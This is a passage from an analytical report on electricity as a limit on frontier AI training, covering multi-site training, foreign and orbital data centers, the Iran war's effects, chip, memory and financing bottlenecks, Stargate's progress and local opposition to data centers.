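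Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 machines contributed, and those generating text used about four times as much compute as those updating the model. At that ratio, a developer with 5 GW for reinforcement learning could keep 1 GW at a central site and spread the other 4 GW over sites with ordinary connections. Pre-training would still need a dedicated network or one of the less proven methods.

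### What the largest companies do

Google has split frontier training runs for years. It trained the first Gemini model across several sites, synchronizing them at every step, according to *Multicluster training*. It also split the training of Gemini 2.5 between buildings. Epoch AI thinks these were close together and drew 20 to 200 MW in total. In May 2025, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

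Meta has given the most detailed recent account of training across several buildings. Lee and colleagues say it trained its Muse Wonder models at Prometheus, where hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings work as one machine. More than 85% of pre-training time went to useful work. Lorica notes that the network spans more than 100 km, and Techstrong.it gives its bandwidth as 16 to 48 petabits per second between each pair of regions. A company can therefore already build the 6 petabits per second of bandwidth in Epoch AI's design, though Meta's links are much shorter than the design's 4,800 km ring.

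Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta with a dedicated optical network. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* describes the network as connecting sites hundreds of miles apart. OpenAI is among the network's users, according to TechInformed. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the manager Alistair Speirs describes it as "a network of sites supporting that one job."

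That doesn't necessarily mean both sites pre-train the same model in sync. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) counts reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation as parts of training, and a company could give each site a different part. Meta's finished models are better evidence that multi-site pre-training works at the frontier, but Meta trained them in buildings close enough together that they probably depend on the same regional grid.

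### Which power shortage this solves

Distributed training helps most when a region has enough power but no single location can supply it all. Even the largest American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances, so a 10 GW campus connected to the grid would need major new lines almost anywhere. Utilities may also prefer several smaller customers, because if an AI company goes bankrupt, a utility can find a new buyer for 400 MW more easily than for 10 GW.

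A developer probably wouldn't need as many as 23 sites. The middle estimate for a frontier run in 2030 is 9 GW, which would take four sites as large as Microsoft's Wisconsin campus is due to be in 2028. Each would need more than 2 GW, but developers are already building sites that large.

Smaller sites don't always get power sooner. Epoch AI reports that connection requests above 200 MW take more than 55 months, and every site in its design is larger than that. Much smaller sites have other problems. Lorica cites a San Francisco simulation in which two AI sites totaling 11 MW overloaded a transformer, and a model of a 25 MW site near Houston that had almost no spare capacity on summer afternoons. A new rule in parts of the eastern United States also counts related sites within a mile of each other as one customer once they total 50 MW.

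The idle gas plants in Epoch AI's design can also supply less power than their spare output suggests. They run rarely because the grid needs them mainly at peak times, and most are in PJM's territory, where reserves are already short. A data center could use their power for most of the year but would have to cut back when other customers needed it. Epoch AI acknowledges that these particular plants probably couldn't supply that much power.

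Splitting a run does little to relieve a national shortage of firm capacity, since 10 GW of chips need about as much generation at 23 sites as at one. It does let a company combine the power it has in different regions or even countries, so the size of its largest run depends less on its largest site and more on its total supply.

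## Moving training clusters abroad

Companies have announced far more AI data centers outside the United States than they have opened. Morgan Stanley expects American data centers to be 33 GW short of power by 2028, even counting their own power plants. The Gulf states alone had announced 8 to 10 GW of AI projects by early 2026, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. If built, those projects could cover roughly a quarter of the shortfall. The foreign sites that are running, or at least have a customer or an opening date, are much smaller.

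| Site | Power | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 473 MW | running |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 MW | running |
| Oracle Batam, Indonesia | 72 MW | running |
| CoreWeave, southern Norway | 42 MW | running |
| Microsoft, Narvik, Norway | 92 MW | due by the end of 2026 |
| Meta and Reliance, Jamnagar, India | 168 MW | agreed in June 2026 |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 200 MW, rising to 1,000 MW | due in December 2026 and January 2028 |

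These figures are Epoch AI's estimates of IT power, except Jamnagar's. The running sites outside China total 587 MW, a little more than half of New Carlisle's power. The projects still to come would add 1,260 MW, or about 1.6 GW with cooling and other overhead, which is 5% of the 33 GW gap. The list is incomplete, and developers will start other sites before 2028, but they would need to build about 20 times as much to fill the gap.

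A frontier developer needs only a small part of that. A foreign gigawatt that came online a year before an American one would be worth a lot to a single company.

### How much sooner a foreign site opens

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated, for ten countries, how long a major developer needs to get from project approval to running chips. The United Arab Emirates was fastest at about 22 months, not counting the effects of the war with Iran, followed by the United States at 24. The estimates were about 34 months for the United Kingdom, 40 for South Korea, 42 for Germany, and two to three years for most of the others. These are rough medians, and they exclude the time needed to find land and get planning permission.

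On these figures, a company that leaves the United States gains two months at best, so the case for going abroad depends on American sites getting slower. In the same paper's financial model of a 100 MW data center, a year's delay costs an American owner about $550 million, which is more than a doubling of electricity prices would cost. The delay also drops the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. A year's delay is plausible for a developer who waits for a grid connection, but less plausible for the companies with the largest clusters, since xAI built Colossus 2 and found power for it in 15 months.

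Norway has some of the cheapest electricity available. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* puts the price of hydropower at the site at 4 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Nscale, the company developing the site, attributes the low prices to abundant hydropower, low local demand and limited transmission, which makes it hard to send the power elsewhere. A data center can use that surplus, but a much larger one would need more transmission lines. Nscale announced 230 MW and hopes to add another 290 MW, with 92 MW due this year. It originally intended the capacity for OpenAI, but Microsoft will rent it instead, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*. The only other Norwegian site in the table is already running but has less than a twentieth of New Carlisle's power, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway*.

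Canada and Finland have cheap power, and their cold weather reduces the electricity needed for cooling. In the Carnegie model, both would overtake the United States if American projects were delayed by a year, but neither is ahead now.

France gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors, and its government has identified sites where large AI data centers can be built with fewer delays. The country's main problem is that it started late. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect France's gigawatt-scale projects to match, at best, what the leading companies built years earlier. The major AI data centers reported in Europe appear to have less combined computing capacity than New Carlisle alone.

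India's obstacle is the time it takes to build. The American company Colt took six years after buying the land to open a 100 MW data center in Mumbai. In the Carnegie model, building a year faster would lift India from fifth to second among the ten countries. Meta chose Jamnagar partly for its energy supply, according to w.media's *Meta and Reliance to build an AI data center in Jamnagar India* (2026), and has an option to expand beyond the first 168 MW.

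The best example of a large foreign site already in use is in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates that the campus in Johor, Malaysia, has 584,000 H100-equivalents, about half as many as Colossus 2. The chips' owner is unknown. Oracle's site in nearby Batam, Indonesia, has about 84,000, according to Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data. The main risk for the region may be US policy, because the government is trying to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips outside China.

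### The Gulf's plans and its chip licences

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such project outside the United States. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project, and OpenAI is to use the first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE.

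The UAE has money and gas, but a 5 GW campus is a lot for a small country to power. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, notes that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. The power isn't especially cheap either. The Next Web reports a prewar price of about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour for industrial users in the Gulf, more than twice the price at Narvik.

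American export rules also limit the campus. Companies need a US licence to ship advanced AI chips to the Gulf, so the US government can decide how fast a site fills up, however much electricity the host has. In return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* cites reports that G42, Oracle or both may acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

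That allowance could delay the project. Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW to hold 253,000 H100-equivalents, or about 100,000 Blackwell chips, which would use one year's allowance. The remaining 800 MW would hold about 260,000 more chips if it used Rubin chips at about 3 kW each, as the plans for Narvik imply. The full gigawatt would then need more than three and a half years' allowance. Unless the US government raises the allowance or licenses other buyers, the site could have power in January 2028 but still lack chips.

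Saudi Arabia's plans center on Humain, a company that had a partnership with Nvidia for up to 600,000 chips. The Abu Dhabi estimate implies 2 kW of IT power per Blackwell chip, so all 600,000 would need about 1.2 GW. Nvidia might supply fewer, and the total is a poor guide to how many are running.

### What the war did

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

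Iran's armed forces also released a video in April naming Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map of its supposed location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

Reuters' sources say the UAE now expects to spread the rest of the 5 GW across several locations instead of one campus. Officials are considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, missile interceptors and even sites inside mountains. The first gigawatt is expected to go ahead at its current site, with some added protection. G42 says work is progressing as planned. How much time or money the changes will take is not publicly known.

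Epoch AI listed no operating capacity at Stargate UAE on November 18 and estimated that the first 200 MW would open in December. But its latest detailed satellite image of the site is from November 2025, before the war, so the December estimate is less certain than its estimates for American sites.

Insurance became much more expensive. Many commercial policies exclude war, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that separate war cover in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. They modeled two outcomes:

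- In a short war, projects open six months late, buildings cost 10% more, and war insurance costs 0.5% of the investment each year. The UAE's returns fall to 1.7% below America's.
- In a long war, the delay is a year, buildings cost 20% more, and insurance costs 1%. The UAE drops to sixth place, 7.8% behind the United States.

Even the long-war case may underestimate the cost of insurance, because the quoted price is 5% of the insured amount. However, an owner could insure only part of the site, and prices may have fallen since that quote.

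The war also raised gas prices, mostly outside the United States. Ships carrying liquefied natural gas could no longer leave through the Strait of Hormuz, which cut off about 20% of the world's supply. Prices in Europe and Asia rose by around 70%, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026). American prices held steady because the country's export terminals were already at capacity, so foreign buyers couldn't bid for more of its gas.

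Expensive gas is unlikely to shut existing data centers, since their chips generate far more revenue than their electricity costs. Planned sites in Europe and Asia are more at risk, because a 10% to 20% increase in total costs could be enough to cancel some of them. The war therefore made the United States more attractive relative to most alternatives, despite its crowded grid.

Epoch AI considered the loss of Gulf investment more important than the loss of Gulf data centers. Gulf investors put tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, and a country that can't export its oil has less to invest. But total spending on AI may soon pass $1 trillion a year, so other investors could replace most of that money. As of March, the UAE and Saudi Arabia said they didn't plan to change their investment strategies.

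*The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argues that commentators were wrong to declare the plans dead after the March strikes. The decision to continue with the first gigawatt supports that view. Epoch AI doubted that the region would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centers, because its economies and workforces are small. If that is right, even a complete halt in the Gulf would reduce the world's training compute only slightly, but the Gulf also could never have solved America's power problem.

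### China has the power but not the chips

China is the best test of whether plentiful electricity is enough. It generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States (Yew and Wen, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026). It also added 543 GW of capacity that year (The Star, *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows*, 2026). The government plans to add another 1,500 GW by 2030. OpenAI has warned that this "electron gap" threatens America's lead in AI.

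Solar and wind made up 434 GW of the 2025 additions, but they produce far less than their rated output on average. The remaining 109 GW, from coal, gas and other sources, is still more than twice what the United States added in a typical year of its gas boom.

Plentiful electricity alone does not seem to determine where the largest clusters are built. China has plenty, but one of its largest AI data centers, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye (2026) reached this figure in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They counted cooling units in satellite images and used the units' type and size to estimate how much heat they can remove, and so how much power the computers can use. They then used Epoch AI's own estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably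 inside.

Horinger has an estimated 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Each 910C has 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the upper end is only 13% of the 1.1 million at Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

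Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger. It has 946 MW of power, 5.6 times the 170 MW that Horinger runs on, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. It also gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt.

Abundant electricity can make up for the inefficiency of Huawei's chips. To match Colossus 2 with its current chips, Huawei would need about 2.3 GW of IT power, which is little for China, a country that adds hundreds of gigawatts a year. The shortage is of chips. On the same sales estimates, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Together they would provide about 690,000 H100-equivalents, less than two thirds of Colossus 2, and would need about 1.5 GW. Epoch AI also assumes that about a quarter of the racks at Horinger are empty, based on a reported occupancy rate for the area, which fits a shortage of chips better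 than a shortage of power.

American export controls keep Huawei from buying the best chipmaking equipment and memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia can use 73 times as much high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as Huawei can. It expects Chinese factories to narrow that to 11 times by 2028, but by then Nvidia should get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte as Huawei. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling its chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home.

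Buying American chips is difficult too. Tom's Hardware describes a rule that Chinese customers may use Nvidia's H200 only inside China. Beijing has told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, so a company that obeys both restrictions can't use the H200 anywhere.

Chinese companies have therefore gone abroad for computing, even though they have more electricity at home. ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign capacity they rent at about 1 million H100-equivalents this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This year's figure is 12 times Horinger's capacity. The 2027 figure now looks doubtful because of American moves in November to block such rentals, described in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026).

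For now, a power shortage in the United States does little to move the largest training runs to China, because China cannot get the chips. If it could, its electricity supply would matter much more. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could supply before 2028 or 2029. China could then power some of the world's largest data centers without the delays American developers face.

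### The risks of training on foreign soil

A frontier model is small enough to steal easily. A model with a trillion parameters (also called weights), stored at 16 bits each, would take up about 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Foreign sites increase the risk because the host government may control the guards, the power supply and some of the staff.

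Developers can reduce the risk by encrypting the weights and limiting the data that leaves the site. A site that trains a model alone needs to send out very little. If its outgoing connection carried only 1 megabit per second, copying those 2 terabytes would take six months. But limiting outgoing data conflicts with splitting a run across borders. Even the slower exchanges that Epoch AI considered for a 10 GW run need about 10 terabits per second, and a link that fast could transmit the whole model in two seconds.

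A host government could also seize the chips or threaten to cut off the power. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* warns that the United States becomes dependent on its partners by placing this infrastructure in their countries. The usual reply is that the host has more to lose. A government that seized a cluster would probably get no more licences, spare parts or new chips, and the seized chips would soon be out of date. The UAE also has investments in the United States that Washington could freeze. This argument is good in normal times but weaker in a crisis, when the host might want only a few months of use.

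Attack is now a real danger for clusters abroad. A developer can keep recent copies of a model in other countries and resume training from them if the cluster is lost. But an attack could still destroy the cluster itself, and Epoch AI puts the cost of the full Stargate UAE site at $37.9 billion. Spreading the site out makes it harder to destroy but brings back the need for fast links between its parts.

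Some of these risks are smaller in allied countries such as Canada, Finland and France. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a coalition of democracies that would approve one another's projects faster and share security research. The drawback is that they found only the UAE to be faster than the United States.

A company can also keep training at home and move some of its inference abroad. Each gigawatt of inference moved abroad frees a gigawatt at home for training. OpenAI spent about as much on inference as on research and development in 2025, so it may have a lot of inference to move. The company would still have to put model weights at the foreign site, but it could send only models it has already released and keep its newest work at home. This seems the most realistic way for foreign power to support American training runs, and it works even if the foreign sites are only a few hundred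 megawatts each.

### Data centers in orbit

Some companies want to avoid the grid by putting chips on satellites. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter, and in some orbits a satellite is almost never in shadow. A 1 GW data center in orbit would need 3 or 4 square kilometers of solar panels and few batteries, compared with about 100 square kilometers of panels and 16 GWh of batteries on the ground.

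Satellites are hard to cool because they can only radiate heat, with no air or water around them to carry it away. A surface at 50°C radiates about 550 watts per square meter, so getting rid of 1 GW of heat would take roughly 0.9 square kilometers of panels radiating from both sides, and more if sunlight warms them.

The panels, radiators and computers all have to be launched. Even at an optimistic 10 kg per kilowatt, a gigawatt would weigh 10,000 tonnes. At $1,500 per kilogram, roughly the list price on the cheapest large rockets in recent years, the launches would cost $15 billion, three times as much as an off-grid gas plant for the same computing. Google has suggested that such satellites would be competitive at $200 per kilogram, which would bring the launches down to $2 billion, but it didn't expect that price until the mid-2030s.

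Repairs are another problem in orbit, because large clusters have frequent faults and no technician could replace the broken chips. The satellite that the start-up Starcloud launched in November 2025 carried a single H100, while Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s.

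## Whether chips, money or local opposition bind first

Electricity limits training compute only if it is the scarcest thing a cluster needs. A developer with 1 GW of power but only enough chips to use half of it would get no more compute from a second gigawatt. In 2026 power and chips both seem to be in short supply, and neither is clearly the tighter limit. Leading developers have so far been able to raise the money they need, and local opposition has mostly delayed projects or moved them.

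### A ranking made in 2024

In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four possible limits would allow in 2030. If the trend continued, the largest run that year would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

| Possible limit | Largest run it would allow in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power, using a network of US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
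| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Delays within each training step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² FLOP |

Epoch AI ranked chip production as the second most binding limit, after power, but was very unsure about it. Its central estimate was that one training run could use 100 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 20 million to 400 million.

Data center power capacity has since grown faster than Epoch AI forecast. It expected American data centers of all kinds to grow from about 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, which would leave about 30 GW for AI. The United States probably had 15 to 22 GW of AI data centers by the end of 2025, and developers are adding well over 10 GW of data centers a year. AI could therefore reach 30 GW around 2027, three years earlier than forecast.

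Chip production is also keeping up. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 22 million H100-equivalents, a figure scaled down from Epoch AI's central estimate. That is slightly more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, when OpenAI had 1.7 million. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If OpenAI's stock of chips grew at that rate and half of it were available for one run, the company would have enough by mid-2029.

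Leading developers can also expand their computing faster than chip production grows for a while, because most AI computing probably goes to other uses, as Epoch AI points out. OpenAI had less than a tenth of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Once leading developers have a much larger share, total chip output will limit them more directly.

### Packaging and memory

An AI chip contains a processor and, beside it, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which are thin memory chips wired together vertically. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the stacks on a very densely wired base so that data can move between them quickly. If either packaging or memory runs short, manufacturers can't finish the chips, however many processors they have.

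Chip packaging and advanced processor production, which Epoch AI named as constraints in 2024, are both still short of capacity. The chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI processors, described capacity for CoWoS, its packaging method, as "extremely tight" in July 2026 (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). TSMC's most advanced processor lines were also short of capacity late in the third quarter (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

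Chip packaging capacity can expand much faster than electricity supply. Packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive, while a large gas turbine takes more than five years. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) describes industry talk that TSMC will package at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027.

Memory will probably take longer. SK Hynix, one of the main manufacturers, expects the shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). The company has sold all its output through 2029 (Schoon, 2026, *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030*). Output may still grow, but customers have already claimed it. SK Hynix also benefits when buyers expect a long shortage, since they are more likely to sign long contracts. Still, its record quarterly revenue of $78.3 billion suggests that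 the demand is real.

Memory makers have a reason to expand carefully. *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, a CSIS analysis (Howell, 2026), warns that today's shortage could lead to overcapacity, as happened to transformer makers in the early 2000s.

These shortages have slowed chip production less than the complaints suggest. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPUs it makes with Google, 65% more than in the second. Epoch AI estimates that their combined computing capacity grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are more powerful. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, the third quarter's shipments would need about 1.7 GW.

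### Telling a chip shortage from a power shortage

If power were the only thing in short supply, chips would pile up in warehouses, buyers would postpone orders, and chip prices would fall. If only chips were short, finished buildings with working power connections would stand empty, and nobody would pay extra to get a generator early.

Public evidence about idle equipment is thin. Microsoft's chief executive warned in 2025 that the company might have chips it could not plug in, but he gave no number. Epoch AI assumes that some racks at Huawei's Horinger site are empty, which would suggest a shortage of chips rather than power, but export controls make China a special case. Companies outside China have little reason to disclose that billions of dollars of equipment is idle.

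Prices suggest that chips and power are both scarce. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes how Nvidia's chips are straining packaging capacity. TSMC would struggle to charge 20% more if its customers had nowhere to install the chips. Developers also pay a premium for a place in the turbine queue. Neither price perfectly reflects current scarcity, because companies order chips and generators well before they need them.

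A rough comparison also shows no large surplus of either chips or data center capacity. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If that grows 2.6-fold in 2026, manufacturers will have added 32 million, which would need about 28 GW of IT power at Colossus 2's ratio of power to H100-equivalents. Estimates of the American share of AI computing run from 50% to 75%, so American sites would need 14 to 21 GW. Forecasts of new American data center capacity in 2026 cover the same range. These figures are too rough to establish so close a match, since some of the new buildings aren't for AI and the newest chips need less power for the same computing. But a severe shortage of only one should have produced a wider gap.

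Computing as a whole is scarce too. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips, which make up about 40% of global AI computing capacity, could generate. The chips could run a large open model at 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for the long requests typical of AI agents. The researchers estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, and found it was growing about tenfold a year while supply grew 3.4-fold.

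The demand figures are very uncertain, partly because nobody knows how large the models behind them are. By Epoch AI's later measure, supply for agents has also grown 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the May estimate implied. Even so, a developer with more customers than it can serve has a strong reason to take computing away from training. That could slow the growth of training runs while power and chip supplies keep growing.

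### Borrowing to build

If recent trends continue, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which goes on things like construction and equipment, will overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before any investment. Epoch AI fitted growth trends to the companies' quarterly accounts from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, and found that capital spending was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%.

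Oracle had already crossed that line, and Amazon was about to. Epoch AI expected Alphabet to cross it in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027, and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. The date for the companies combined could shift by about a quarter either way, depending on when the cash flow trend starts. Advisor Perspectives (2026), an investment site, says the crossing had already happened by the second quarter.

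Companies that cross the line can keep building, but they have to find money elsewhere. If both trends continued, outside money would have to cover more than a quarter of their capital spending a year after the crossing and nearly half after two years. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects capital spending of $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

So far the five companies have found the money they need. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has sold bonds, according to The Decoder. All five are profitable, and all but Oracle have large cash reserves. Epoch AI's projection also leaves out any extra cash the new data centers might earn.

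AI developers have less cash than these companies and a shorter record for lenders to judge, but Anthropic raised money anyway. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, it announced a $50 billion construction plan. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan.

About $34.5 billion of the financing pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPUs. Investors lend the money to a company set up solely for this deal, which buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom covers much of any remaining loss.

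| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, repaid before B | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | yes |
| A2, repaid before B | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

The last row is the best evidence that lenders will take a risk on Anthropic itself. If the A2 lenders had demanded the B rate, Anthropic's deal would have cost about $660 million more a year. A company of its size could afford that, but it isn't clear that lenders would have supplied $24 billion without Broadcom's promise.

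The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent them for Anthropic's use, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Hutcheson concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That seems right for the next year or two, especially since Anthropic's revenue had passed an annual rate of $47 billion by May 2026.

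It is less convincing for 2030. Broadcom and its partners want to support more than 20 GW of similar deployments through 2028. At the price of the first deal, those would cost up to $690 billion. If Broadcom gave every deal the same support, its maximum loss could reach $580 billion. It would face most of those losses at once, because a slump in AI demand would hurt all its customers.

Some people in the industry think capital is already becoming the main bottleneck. The Information made that case when it introduced a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These smaller cloud companies can't borrow as easily as Microsoft, so they should feel a shortage of money first. Frontier training depends more on the best-funded developers, whose spending is still rising. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI.

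### The dispute over late data centers

Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that builders had started on only a third of the 12 GW of American data centers planned for the year. Other outlets soon turned this into a claim that half of the planned data centers were late or canceled.

The figures came from Sightline Climate, a research firm. Latitude Media reports that the firm counted at least 16 GW planned worldwide across 140 projects, with 5 GW under construction. A quarter of the projects hadn't disclosed a source of power. Sightline expected 30% to 50% of the large data centers due in 2026 to open late, compared with 26% in 2025. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) quotes an analyst at the firm who still expected 2026 to beat the record set in 2025.

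In a June rebuttal for SemiAnalysis, *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that Sightline missed much of the real construction, citing more than 5 GW that the two largest cloud companies alone were building for themselves. They also say most of the supposedly late projects were never going to open in 2026. For example, one developer announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due that year, but satellite images showed no sign of work. In the previous six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its own year-end forecast by about 1% for sites that large cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for sites they rent.

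A third count, SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16*, falls between the two and disputes SemiAnalysis's forecast of 21 GW for the year. SynMax, which sells satellite data, found that land had not yet been cleared for about 2 GW of the 21 GW, and that several more gigawatts would have to open sooner than similar projects usually do. SynMax agrees with SemiAnalysis that sites under construction are mostly on schedule. It says the delay comes before construction, when developers are still looking for power, permits and local consent.

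Even SynMax's lower figure is more than the 12 GW that Bloomberg counted as planned, so Bloomberg's list must have been incomplete. SemiAnalysis and SynMax both sell data, but they agree that the year's new capacity will be at least 14 GW. If SynMax is right, a quarter to a third of the 21 GW will be delayed, but most of it will still be added that year.

### Stargate's plans and results

Stargate, the $500 billion project of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, shows how far planned capacity can exceed operating capacity. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reviewed the project's seven US sites, which are due to have more than 9 GW of facility power in total. Only the Abilene site was running, with about 0.3 GW.

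| Site | Planned facility power | Main power source | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | on-site gas and grid | late 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | on-site gas | late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico (Project Jupiter) | 2.2 GW | on-site gas | late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | mostly new plants built for the site | late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | grid | late 2028 |
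| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | grid | late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | probably grid | unknown |

Epoch AI first estimated Abilene's power at 0.6 GW, then halved the estimate within a week after a post by Oracle implied that fewer buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) also moved the date for the last two buildings from July to November. Construction progress is visible from above, but it is much harder to tell whether the chips inside a finished building have power.

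Amazon began its grid-connected New Carlisle site at about the same time as the Stargate site in Abilene. New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Abilene's third and fourth buildings were due that month but were still not running in June. Problems with power and cooling equipment also took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter. Abilene has since nearly caught up, with about 1.15 GW of facility power in November.

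OpenAI also dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW. Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW, so OpenAI lost a site but the total capacity being built did not fall.

How many projects count as late also depends on the due dates used. Tom's Hardware lists Shackelford County as a 1.4 GW project due in the second half of 2026 and notes that only one of its buildings showed signs of development in April. Epoch AI gives late 2026 for the first building and late 2028 for the whole campus, so on that schedule most of the 1.4 GW was never due in 2026.

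Predictions of delay can also be wrong. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues expected Project Jupiter to get its first power in 2029, but by September others at SemiAnalysis expected its gas to arrive in spring 2027.

Stargate has taken about two and a half years to bring its first gigawatt online. The next stage will be harder, because the project plans to add more than 8 GW by the end of 2028.

### Votes, moratoria and household bills

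On November 3, 2026, American voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, as Arshad reports. In a University of Pennsylvania survey that summer, 61% of adults opposed new data centers in their area, including 70% of those under 30.

Governments have begun to act too. New York State placed a moratorium on new data centers in the summer, according to Horton. Some states now require developers to supply their own power, including Delaware, which acted in August, according to Arshad. These requirements address the complaint that data centers raise other people's bills, but they can lead to new complaints because on-site plants usually burn gas and need air permits.

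In a *Nature Energy* study of four American grids, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that data centers raised wholesale electricity prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and nearly 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth. Wholesale power makes up 30% to 50% of a household bill, so a 20% rise would add 6% to 10% to the bill if suppliers passed it on in full.

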